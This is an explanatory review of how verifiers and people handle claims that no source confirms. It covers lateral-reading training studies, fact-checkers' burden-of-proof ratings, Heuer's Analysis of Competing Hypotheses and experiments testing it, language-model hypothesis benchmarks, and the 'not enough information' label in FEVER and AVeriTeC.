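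Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a sample two or three times as large might have given different results. They also chose the websites, and strategies that work on sites with hidden sponsors may work less well elsewhere. A bigger limitation for a verifier is that nobody had to decide what to believe about an event that no source had reported. The tasks tested whether people could judge a source, and each had an answer somewhere on the web.

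The study's closest example of an inference from silence came about by accident. Checker A, looking into the Employment Policies Institute, found a quotation from a *New York Times* reporter who had visited its address and seen no evidence that it had an office there. She concluded that it wasn't a legitimate organisation. The inference is strong because the reporter had gone to look, and an institute with its own staff would be hard to miss at its own address. But the reporter had made the search, and Checker A's skill was in finding his account of it in about two minutes.

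### What do fact-checkers do when nothing confirms a claim?

Lateral reading is only part of fact-checking. Graves studied professional fact-checkers at work and divided their method into five steps. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lists these as choosing a claim, contacting the speaker, tracing the claim, dealing with experts, and showing one's work. Three of the steps can produce evidence when a search finds none. A fact-checker can ask the claimant how they know, trace the claim back to its origin, or ask someone else who would know.

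Asking the claimant can do more than searching when coverage is poor. An empty search lowered the probability of the school vote only from 20% to about 19%. Suppose someone who had really learned of the vote could explain how they did, perhaps by forwarding the agenda, seven times out of ten, and someone who had made it up could give a convincing answer one time in ten. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) If the claimant has no convincing answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.9, or a third, and the probability of the vote falls from 19% to about 7%. A convincing answer would raise it to about 62%. A phone call to the council's clerk would probably settle the matter.

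Some organisations have turned the claimant's duty to answer into a rule. PolitiFact rates statements on its Truth-O-Meter, a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Under the principles it published for its Florida edition, people are accountable for their factual claims and should be able to supply evidence. PolitiFact's staff also try to verify the statement, but "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, raters also go by what was known at the time.

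During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, had paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", which its scale defines as inaccurate and ridiculous. But a reporter for the journalism publication Nieman Lab, who had been watching PolitiFact's editors at work, wrote that nobody could know whether the claim was true until someone produced evidence.

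The missing evidence only weakly supports that rating. Nobody had published proof that Romney paid no taxes, but tax returns are private, so proof would probably have been missing even if Reid was right. The likelihood ratio of its absence is therefore close to 1. Reid's own failure to produce evidence counts for more, although he might have been protecting his source. Most of the case against the claim has to come from its low prior probability, since paying no tax for ten years would be remarkable for a man with Romney's income. Together these points make the claim doubtful, but they don't show that it is inaccurate.

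The rating makes more sense as a judgment of Reid, who made a damaging accusation he couldn't support. A burden-of-proof rule determines who has to produce evidence, and it discourages people from making things up. Applying it doesn't require estimating how likely evidence would have been to surface. Read literally, the rule would count equally against the dam story and the school story if neither claimant could back them up. Sharon's check of the bridge video was closer to a true inference from silence, because it relied on the absence of the news reports that a real collapse would have produced.

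Other outlets have ratings for claims they can't settle. Snopes rates a claim "Unproven" when its staff find the available evidence "inconclusive or self-contradictory". It gave this rating to a story that 200 Nebraska farmers kept silent at an auction so that a man could get his farm back, the kind of local event that might leave few records. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* series uses "Unfounded" for statements without enough evidence to back them up. The editors introduced it to call out people whose statements nobody could confirm or disprove, and had to consider what to do when evidence later turned up.

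"Unfounded" fits the claims about the dam and the school equally well. Under Snopes's definition, a checker could distinguish them by deciding that the lack of reports is conclusive for the dam but not for the school, but the definition doesn't specify when a lack of reports is conclusive. Snopes's *Fact Check Ratings* warns that a one-word rating can be misleading for a complicated topic. It can also mislead about a simple claim if readers can't tell from it whether a report was to be expected. Fact-checkers can explain this in the accompanying article, whereas benchmarks for verifiers usually keep only the label.

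### Can people learn to read laterally?

Trials of lateral reading mostly measure how well people judge sources, which is only part of what a verifier needs. But they do show whether people who learn the steps also get better at reaching the right answer.

Brodsky and colleagues tested a course for first-year students at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. Four instructors each taught the lateral reading lessons to at least one class and their usual civics lessons to at least one other, which gave 136 trained students and 94 controls. The trained students learned to look for trusted coverage of the claim, find the original version of an article or image, investigate the source, and "circle back", or restart the search, if they got stuck. They spent three class sessions on these four moves and three more practising on material about immigration, with online homework.

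At the end, the trained students were more likely than the controls to read laterally and to judge the information correctly. Those who improved tended to have attempted more of the online assignments. However, some trained students never read laterally in the final test despite weeks of instruction, and Brodsky and colleagues did not know whether the gains would last.

The assessment left out circling back because it is hard to measure with test problems. Circling back is the only one of the four moves that deals with a failed search. It has students try again, which is sensible after one bad query, but the lessons as Brodsky and colleagues describe them include no rule for when to stop and conclude that a report, if one existed, would have turned up by now.

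*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in judging the credibility of sources, with 17,120 participants in total. On average, trained groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untrained ones (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trained person did better than about 66% of the untrained ones.

Lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55 across 14 studies. The other three approaches, which teach people to think like historians, to examine a document's origins, or to compare several documents, averaged between 0.35 and 0.42. Fendt and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm when testing for statistical significance, rather than the usual 5%. Lateral reading's lead over the other approaches combined was significant at their threshold (p = 0.093) but would not be at 5%.

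Results varied widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would be expected to fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17. So training usually helps, but a particular course could do nothing or even some harm. The average effect is also in some doubt. Fendt and colleagues think publication bias is unlikely, and correcting for it by one method lowers the effect only to 0.36. But 51% of the effects in their data were statistically significant, when by another of their estimates only 16% should have been. Such a gap usually suggests that researchers published their successes more readily than their failures.

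Training also affected how people searched more than how they judged credibility, with average effects of 0.51 and 0.29 respectively. The meta-analysis excludes studies that trained people only to check claims, so neither figure measures how well people would handle a claim like the dam burst.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned to read laterally to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others learned to search for information about specific claims. Both groups became slightly better at distinguishing what deserved trust from what didn't, but some of the gains were too small to tell apart from zero. Lateral reading worked mainly by lowering trust in bad sources, while searching for claims raised trust in good ones.

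Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trained groups from the control group. Discernment had improved in all the groups, so the training had not simply worn off. Perhaps the first round of questions had made everyone more careful, in which case the lessons added little to the effect of being tested. *Rhyme or reason* (2026) points out that there is little other evidence on how long the effects of such training last.

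### Searching can make false news more convincing

The German trial found no sign that either lesson backfired. Telling people to search without teaching them how is riskier. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict determined whether an article counted as true or as false or misleading.

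In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half of about 3,000 people to search online before judging whether an article was true. Searching raised the chance that someone would rate a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of 19%. In three further experiments, people judged an article before and after searching. Belief in false articles rose by about 7 points in each, even when the articles were several months old and corrections had had time to appear, and when they were about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily. In the first of these three experiments, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

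These three experiments had no group that judged twice without searching, so part of the change may come from thinking again. The fifth experiment doesn't have this weakness because it compared people who had to search on Google with people who didn't. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points.

Searching often raised belief in true articles too, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In both experiments, belief rose more for true news than for false news, and searching seems to have made people more trusting in general. But when people judged the same article twice, searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones.

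In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google searches and the results. About 9% of the queries were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Searching for a claimant's own phrases can lead to a data void, where almost all the available sources are low-quality ones that repeat the claim.

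Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a fair number of unreliable sites. Among people whose results came only from very reliable sites, it neither rose nor fell, and they were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched. A skilled checker would often become more doubtful if ten reputable sites came up and none of them reported a dramatic story, so it's disappointing that belief didn't fall. This doesn't prove that people ignored the lack of coverage. Some of the reputable pages may have confirmed parts of the article, and because people wrote their own queries, those who got good results may have differed from the rest in other ways. Aslett and colleagues say the link between poor results and false belief is a correlation too.

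Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, revisited 765 queries about misleading articles from the fifth experiment. People who ended up rejecting the article had made slightly more queries, 1.82 on average against 1.53, and had used fewer words from the headline. Their later queries moved further from the headline's wording, while people who ended up believing the article kept using it.

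The same researchers then had a language model write the queries. They gave Llama 3, a small (8-billion-parameter) model that is now well out of date, the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text of each false article. They scored the results with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites out of 100. Queries based on the headline and first paragraph got the best results, averaging 95.3, and queries based on the full text got the worst, averaging 94.1. That difference is tiny. All the scores were high, probably because the articles were more than two years old and many false copies had disappeared. The full text produced worse results because the model tended to put more of an article's vocabulary into its queries when it read more of the article.

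Elsweiler and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 200 people searched for information about a false article. Four of the five groups saw a tip on the search page, such as using their own words or making several queries, and the fifth saw none. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the results. Among people told to read all the results before writing a query, 78% recognised the false article, compared with 60% of those with no tip. The researchers hadn't planned to test for this difference, and each group had only about 40 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

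Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated them as less credible after searching for information about them. Much reliable writing about the pandemic existed by then, but that was also true for the COVID-19 articles in Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains their results.

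### Copying the procedure into a model

*Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, accepts that lateral reading can work but objects that people need the willpower to do it every time. This is much less of a problem for software, because a developer can make a verifier follow the same steps for every claim, such as searching for the organisation behind a page before reading the page, or reading all the search results before opening one.

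The developer should also control the wording of queries. A verifier that searches in the claimant's own words will tend to find copies of the claim, which makes a false claim look corroborated. It may also miss real reports, since a news agency might write about flooding below a reservoir and never use the phrase in the rumour. In that case, finding no reports isn't evidence against the claim. For the dam, the verifier could search for the river, the nearest towns and the emergency service, and leave out the number of dead.

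A verifier trained to search like a fact-checker may not judge evidence as well as one. In Fendt and colleagues' meta-analysis, people's searching improved more than their judgment, and the same could happen with a model. A developer would need to test the verdicts separately, on claims where the searches are equally good and only the coverage differs. If the judge isn't told which searches failed, as in most variants of Pavlíček and colleagues' system, better searching helps only when there is evidence to find.

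A verifier that only has a search tool can't follow the whole procedure. It can't phone the council's clerk, and it usually can't ask the person who posted the claim how they know. It can still work out who would know. A verdict of NEI on the school vote would be more useful if it included the council's name and a note that its clerk could confirm the vote, because the reader could then phone the clerk.

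Fact-checkers also use knowledge that the steps don't include. Checker D could pick out the reliable results because she recognised the news organisations, and skipped one site partly because she didn't recognise it. A verifier needs similar knowledge about coverage, such as whether a local paper sends anyone to council meetings. Fact-checkers' published verdicts are a poor place to learn it. A model trained on burden-of-proof ratings could learn to treat unsupported claims as false, and would then call the school vote false because nobody had offered proof.

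## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgment?

One-word ratings from journalists rarely show whether anyone should have expected a report. Intelligence analysts have a written procedure that explicitly includes this question, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). It is the best known of the structured analytic techniques, which are meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised ACH and explained it in a chapter of the same name in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

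These techniques were optional until a 2004 US law required agencies to use them, after the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, still calls Heuer's work widely influential. A developer could easily put ACH into a verifier's instructions, so it matters whether ACH helps the analysts it was designed for.

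### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. They can miss that the same evidence fits other answers equally well. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes them compare all the reasonable answers at once.

In step 1, the analyst lists the hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who think differently. The dam story has at least three: it is true, someone invented it, or it is a garbled version of something smaller, such as a flooded underpass. Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis just because it is unproven, since people stop looking for evidence for a hypothesis once they have dropped it.

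Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions. Heuer also tells analysts to record what is missing. For each hypothesis, they should ask what they would expect to see if it were true. If they don't see it, they should ask whether it hasn't happened, is hard to observe, is being hidden, or hasn't been looked for. The steps an enemy hasn't taken to prepare for an attack may reveal more than the steps it has taken. Heuer compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that didn't bark.

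In step 3, the analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then works across each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but has little diagnostic value for choosing between illnesses. In Bayesian terms, diagnostic evidence has a likelihood ratio far from 1.

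Here is a matrix for the dam, with invented evidence. C means consistent, N neutral, I inconsistent and II very inconsistent. The scores follow a common version of ACH, in which I counts as −1, II as −2, and C and N as 0.

| Evidence | The story is true | Someone invented it | It is a garbled version of a smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posted the story | C | C | C |
| No agency has reported it | II | C | C |
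| The emergency service posted about a kitchen fire but no flood | II | C | I |
| Heavy rain fell upstream yesterday | C | N | C |
| Total | −4 | 0 | −1 |

Step 4 is to reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence with no diagnostic value. The first row can be deleted because someone would have posted the story in all three cases. The row for missing coverage stays because it distinguishes a real disaster from the other two explanations. It doesn't distinguish an invention from a garbled report, since no agency would report a deadly dam burst in either case.

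In step 5, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. In step 6, the analyst asks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence and whether those could be wrong. For the dam, this would mean checking that the search tool was working and that it covered the news agencies. In steps 7 and 8, the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are and names future events that would change the assessment. For example, a verifier could tell the reader that a statement from the dam's operator would change its verdict.

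Heuer illustrates the value of this with India's nuclear tests in 1998. US intelligence agencies had reported no sign that India would test soon. But a government planning a test might well hide its preparations to avoid foreign pressure, so the lack of signs was weak evidence that no test was coming. Heuer advises anyone tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether, if the hypothesis were true, they could "realistically expect to see evidence of it". A verifier that asked this would get different answers for the dam and the school.

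### Where the matrix departs from Bayes' rule

Heuer mentions an optional refinement in which the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. With the figures used earlier for the dam, the row for missing coverage would be 0.27, 0.98 and 0.98. Multiplying the probabilities in each column together, and then by the hypothesis's prior, would give Bayes' rule if the items of evidence were independent.

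Analysts usually add up scores for each hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, criticise the version that intelligence organisations teach, which ignores all evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and one item counts strongly against it. The hypothesis scores −2 because the rule counts only the item against it. A rival with almost no support and one mild inconsistency scores −1 and wins. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that evidence can falsify a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single observation rarely refutes a claim about a particular event.

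Heuer called the count a rough ranking and told analysts to overrule it when it conflicted with their judgment. A verifier that follows the written procedure literally lacks this safeguard.

The count also leaves out priors. In the dam matrix, invention scores one point better than the garbled report. Suppose that garbled reports are three times as common as inventions, and that the emergency service would fail to mention a small flood four times in ten. Its silence then reduces the odds in favour of the garbled report from 3:1 to 1.2:1. If heavy rain is twice as probable when there has been a small flood as when there hasn't, the rain raises the odds to 2.4:1. The garbled report is therefore more probable by Bayes' rule, even though the matrix ranks invention higher. An analyst could add a row saying that deadly dam bursts are rare, but that row would take at most two points off the story's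 score, however rare the bursts are.

This matters even more for the school. Suppose 60% of claims like the one about the council vote are true. A failed search, with its likelihood ratio of 0.92, lowers that only to about 58%. But someone filling in a matrix might mark the missing report as slightly inconsistent with a real vote and consistent with an invented one, which would put invention ahead by a point. A careful analyst would mark the row as neutral, but the procedure doesn't specify how weak evidence must be to count as neutral. ACH could therefore lead a verifier to over-close, even though it prompts the right question about coverage.

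Dependent evidence causes a similar problem. If ten newspapers all wait for the same news agency, their silence adds little to the agency's. Giving each newspaper its own row would take up to 20 points off the dam story's score for one missing report. People do make this mistake. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH users in that experiment tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

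### What happened when researchers tested it?

Agencies adopted ACH without much testing. Mandel and colleagues note that a US government manual calls it highly effective but cites no evidence. They ran a randomised test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half had just received ACH training and had to follow its eight steps. The others used whatever approach they liked and were trained afterwards.

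The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a fictional region's population. They learned how common 12 features were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, and which of these the man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from Bayes' rule, assuming that the features were independent within each tribe. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to the tribe with 30% of the population and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest tribe.

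| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of the clues and the clues' real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so both groups did poorly on a problem that gave them all the numbers they needed. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate, but with so few analysts, these differences could be due to chance. The test shows that ACH had no large benefit for accuracy, but it provides only weak evidence that ACH did harm.

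ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were useful, and the difference was large and statistically significant. In the control group, the analysts who were best at this were also more accurate, but in the ACH group they were no more accurate than the rest. Perhaps working across the rows taught people to compare clues, but the crude scoring kept them from using what they learned. Mandel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call speculative. This suggests that a verifier should still compare evidence against several hypotheses but replace the scoring method.

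*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked, so it is not an independent replication. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and most of them used supporting evidence despite the rule against it. They were also less likely than the control group to use the tribes' base rates. In the control group, 80% arranged the information in a matrix without being told to, so the two groups' methods differed less than the design intended. Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

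Defenders of ACH could object that real evidence doesn't come as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel ran a test with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts. Participants judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, they read a background check with a result such as "likely" and statements from two informants, along with ratings of the informants' reliability. Participants had already said what probabilities they attached to the words and ratings, so the researchers could compare each person's conclusions with those Bayes' rule implied from that person's own numbers.

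ACH users did no better than the control group on any measure. When two cases had the same structure with the roles reversed, ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Both groups were far too cautious. The conclusions implied by their own numbers were on average 33 points away from 50%, but their actual answers, adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

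In the ACH group, evidence that participants considered no better than a coin toss still had about a third of the effect of evidence they considered certain. They seem to have marked a statement as supporting whatever it asserted, regardless of how likely the speaker was to be right. A verifier that did this would count an anonymous post about the dam as evidence that it had burst, even though someone inventing the story would have posted the same thing.

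These experiments tested only part of what Heuer proposed. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, and participants didn't have to decide whether a report was missing or what its absence meant. ACH's prompt to look for missing evidence could still be useful, even if the scores aren't.

Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. In a later test, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets without ACH training chose between hypotheses in ready-made matrices. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH's scoring rule requires. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately, compared with a third of those who looked only at opposing evidence. The one-third figure is unreliable because that group had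 only about nine people.

The layout of the matrix may not help either. In a related experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, most of those who saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses in columns, relied only on supporting evidence, while most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows did not.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also found no confirmation bias for ACH to correct. The law students in the study preferred questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they had been trained in ACH. The trained students didn't apply the method properly, and only about a third of them used the matrix.

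### Arithmetic and averaging as alternatives

Mandel and colleagues found that simple corrections after the fact helped much more than ACH. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all the difference in error between the groups, so most of the ACH group's extra error came from giving every tribe too high a probability.

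Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Averaging the answers of groups of three achieved most of that gain. The researchers caution against attributing this to the wisdom of crowds, because averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it didn't do for random answers, so the analysts' judgments contained some shared information.

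A developer could apply both corrections to a verifier by having it give probabilities for all the hypotheses, making them add up to 100%, and averaging several runs. This would reduce random variation between runs but wouldn't correct an error that every run shares, such as assuming that newspapers cover village councils.

Training can also work if it teaches people how to combine evidence. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts comparable problems before and immediately after a brief lesson that used trees to divide a population into groups. For the dam, an analyst could imagine 1,000 similar claims, of which 200 are true. By the earlier figures, a search would find nothing for 54 of the true claims and 784 of the false ones. So 54 of the 838 unconfirmed claims are true, or about 6%. The base rate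 is hard to forget because the tree starts with it.

After the lesson, analysts' probabilities were more coherent and closer to those given by Bayes' rule. The share of analysts who always chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

### Is the audit trail worth having anyway?

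Defenders of structured techniques can reply that the techniques were never meant only to improve accuracy. Heuer did not promise that the matrix would give correct answers. He valued it partly as an audit trail that shows what an analyst considered and lets colleagues find exactly where they disagree. The US National Academies similarly describe structured methods as ways to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgment.

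This is a good argument for using something like a matrix in a verifier. If a row recorded that no agency had reported the dam burst and listed the agencies searched, the judge would know which searches had found nothing. Readers could also see that the verdict depended on those agencies' silence, and challenge it if the search had missed an agency.

*GroundWork* (2026) shows how a matrix can help even when it doesn't settle the question. In one scenario, a tool based on a language model collects evidence on two opposing five-year forecasts about dependence on China for magnets, and marks in a matrix how each item bears on both. The matrix shows that much of the evidence doesn't separate the forecasts, because it describes problems that both take for granted. This directs attention to whether other countries can expand their own production fast enough. The scenario is a demonstration on one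 question and doesn't show that users reach better conclusions.

An audit trail is less useful if it doesn't reflect how someone reached a conclusion. In the experiment with 50 analysts, ACH users' ratings of the clues were almost unrelated to their accuracy. Their final conclusions were also less likely than the control group's to match the judgments they had made just before. A matrix can also hide disagreements. Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against B. If they differ only in how readily they use the −2 score, one will find A less likely, another B, and the third will call it a tie. A verifier should therefore record the reason for each cell's score, such as which sources it searched and why they would have reported the event.

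### Giving the techniques to language models

The experiments on people supplied the hypotheses, but a verifier would have to generate its own. In *Before the Action* (2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues tested this ability with a benchmark, HypoArena. Its 988 cases come from documents such as research papers, company filings and accident reports. The researchers used a language model to remove the conclusions, then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts, with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

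Each model did this in a baseline mode, where it answered in one pass, and in an agent mode, where it could choose from 12 analytic skills and apply them in sequence. The skills included ACH, checking assumptions, arranging events in time, and arguing against the leading hypothesis. Another language model compared the results in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. A statistical model turned the outcomes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

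The table compares the two modes. The scientific cases cover biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and the analytical ones cover finance, computer failures and accidents. The last two columns average the changes across the three fields in each group.

| Model | Baseline rating | Overall change with skills | Change in scientific cases | Change in analytical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
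| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1578 | +9 | −12 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1511 | 0 | −18 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1502 | +3 | −31 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1488 | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| GLM-5 | 1474 | +7 | −7 | +22 |
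| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | +26 | +10 | +42 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1433 | −5 | −40 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1405 | +6 | −12 | +24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1358 | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +33 | +144 |

Overall, nine models improved and six got worse, though many of the changes were tiny compared with the 337-point gap between the best and worst baselines. A model's baseline strength did little to predict whether the skills would help it. The type of case mattered more. The skills raised the ratings of 11 models in the analytical cases but only 3 in the scientific ones.

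One possible reason is that the skills come from intelligence work, which is more like investigating an accident than planning an experiment. Another is that the scientific cases required a single hypothesis while the analytical ones allowed several, and techniques that generate alternatives may help more when the model can submit them all. A verifier's task resembles the analytical cases because it investigates an event, but like the scientific cases it usually requires a single answer.

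Zhong and colleagues saw a related problem, which they call candidate compression, in some of the models' working notes. A model would use the skills to identify several plausible explanations, then leave most of them out of its final answer. A verifier could similarly recognize that the dam story might be a garbled report of a flooded underpass, then return NEI without mentioning it.

The gains also depend on how the answers are scored. When the same judge rated each set of hypotheses separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the skills lowered the average score of 12 models, left 2 unchanged and raised only Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Even Kimi K2.5, which had gained 88 points in the paired comparisons, fell from 4.08 to 4.02. Zhong and colleagues trust the paired comparisons more, because nearly all the separate scores were above 4 and barely distinguished the models. The judge's ranking of the models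 in the paired comparisons also agreed closely with that of human experts. Still, the benefit is not well established, because it mostly disappears when the answers are scored separately.

The models chose their own skills, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH. HypoArena also rates how well-grounded and useful hypotheses are, not whether a model picks the true one. A better test for a verifier would use claims with known answers and compare a full ACH matrix with a single question about whether a report would be expected. It would include both well-covered events like the dam burst and poorly covered ones like the school vote.

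## What do fact-checking benchmarks teach about missing evidence?

A benchmark is a set of claims with agreed answers and a rule for scoring a system's verdicts. Developers use benchmarks to both train and rank verifiers, so verifiers tend to learn whatever answers score well. Most fact-checking benchmarks have a "not enough information" (NEI) label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The label seldom depends on whether anyone would have reported the event if it had happened.

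### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

FEVER, which Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, set the pattern for later benchmarks. Its claims come from Wikipedia, and annotators made the false ones by altering true sentences. The verifier searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia for evidence. False claims made this way usually have counter-evidence, because Wikipedia still contains the original fact. For example, one false claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, but Wikipedia describes it as Spanish-language. Annotators labeled a claim NEI (not enough info) when nothing in Wikipedia supported or refuted it.

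A verifier earns credit for a supported or refuted claim only if it gives the right label and finds the right evidence. For a "not enough info" (NEI) claim, it needs only the label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the first competition's winning system labelled 68.2% of claims correctly and scored 64.2% once evidence counted. A verifier that refuted a claim because it found no corroboration would earn no credit, since it would have no passage to cite. That is reasonable for FEVER, because an old copy of Wikipedia would not mention a dam bursting last night, whether or not one had.

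AVeriTeC replaced the altered sentences with 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One annotator reads the fact-checking article, turns the investigation into questions, and answers them from web pages. Another annotator then sees only the claim, the questions and the answers, and chooses a verdict. If that verdict differs from the first annotator's, new annotators repeat both steps, and the project discards the claim if the verdicts still differ. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the NEI label for claims for which the annotators couldn't find enough evidence.

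Annotators can also mark a question as unanswerable, and they did so for 4% of questions. These marks record that someone looked for a particular fact and didn't find it, so AVeriTeC contains some of the data needed for inference from silence. The double check may remove part of that data, though. If one annotator treats a missing announcement as a refutation and the other treats it as NEI, the claim goes back for another round and may be discarded.

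AVeriTeC lets annotators use common sense to fill gaps in the evidence. In one example, the claim is that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows that only 33% had been by 31 January. Both figures could be true, but an annotator can reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. AVeriTeC therefore already allows annotators to judge a claim improbable when they have relevant evidence to base that judgment on.

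AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that mislead by leaving something out. One example is the claim that the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed carbon dioxide emissions rising by 3.4%. The label distinguishes disagreement between sources from a lack of evidence, but it doesn't distinguish the dam from the school, because no source has mentioned either.

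### Ignoring NEI costs little

In AVeriTeC competitions, a correct verdict counts only if the system's evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 21 teams. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a later competition on claims that combine text with images. The table gives the percentage of claims on which a system earned credit, overall and by correct label.

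| Competition and system | Overall | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: TUDA_MAI (1st) | 63 | 64 | 73 | 12 | 19 |
| 2024: HUMANE (2nd) | 57 | 76 | 62 | 1 | 12 |
| 2024: Dunamu-ml (4th) | 50 | 69 | 50 | 31 | 12 |
| 2024: Papelo (5th) | 48 | 45 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026: HUMANE (1st) | 55 | 65 | 57 | 0 | 29 |
| 2026: ADA-AGGR (2nd) | 54 | 63 | 57 | 5 | 0 |
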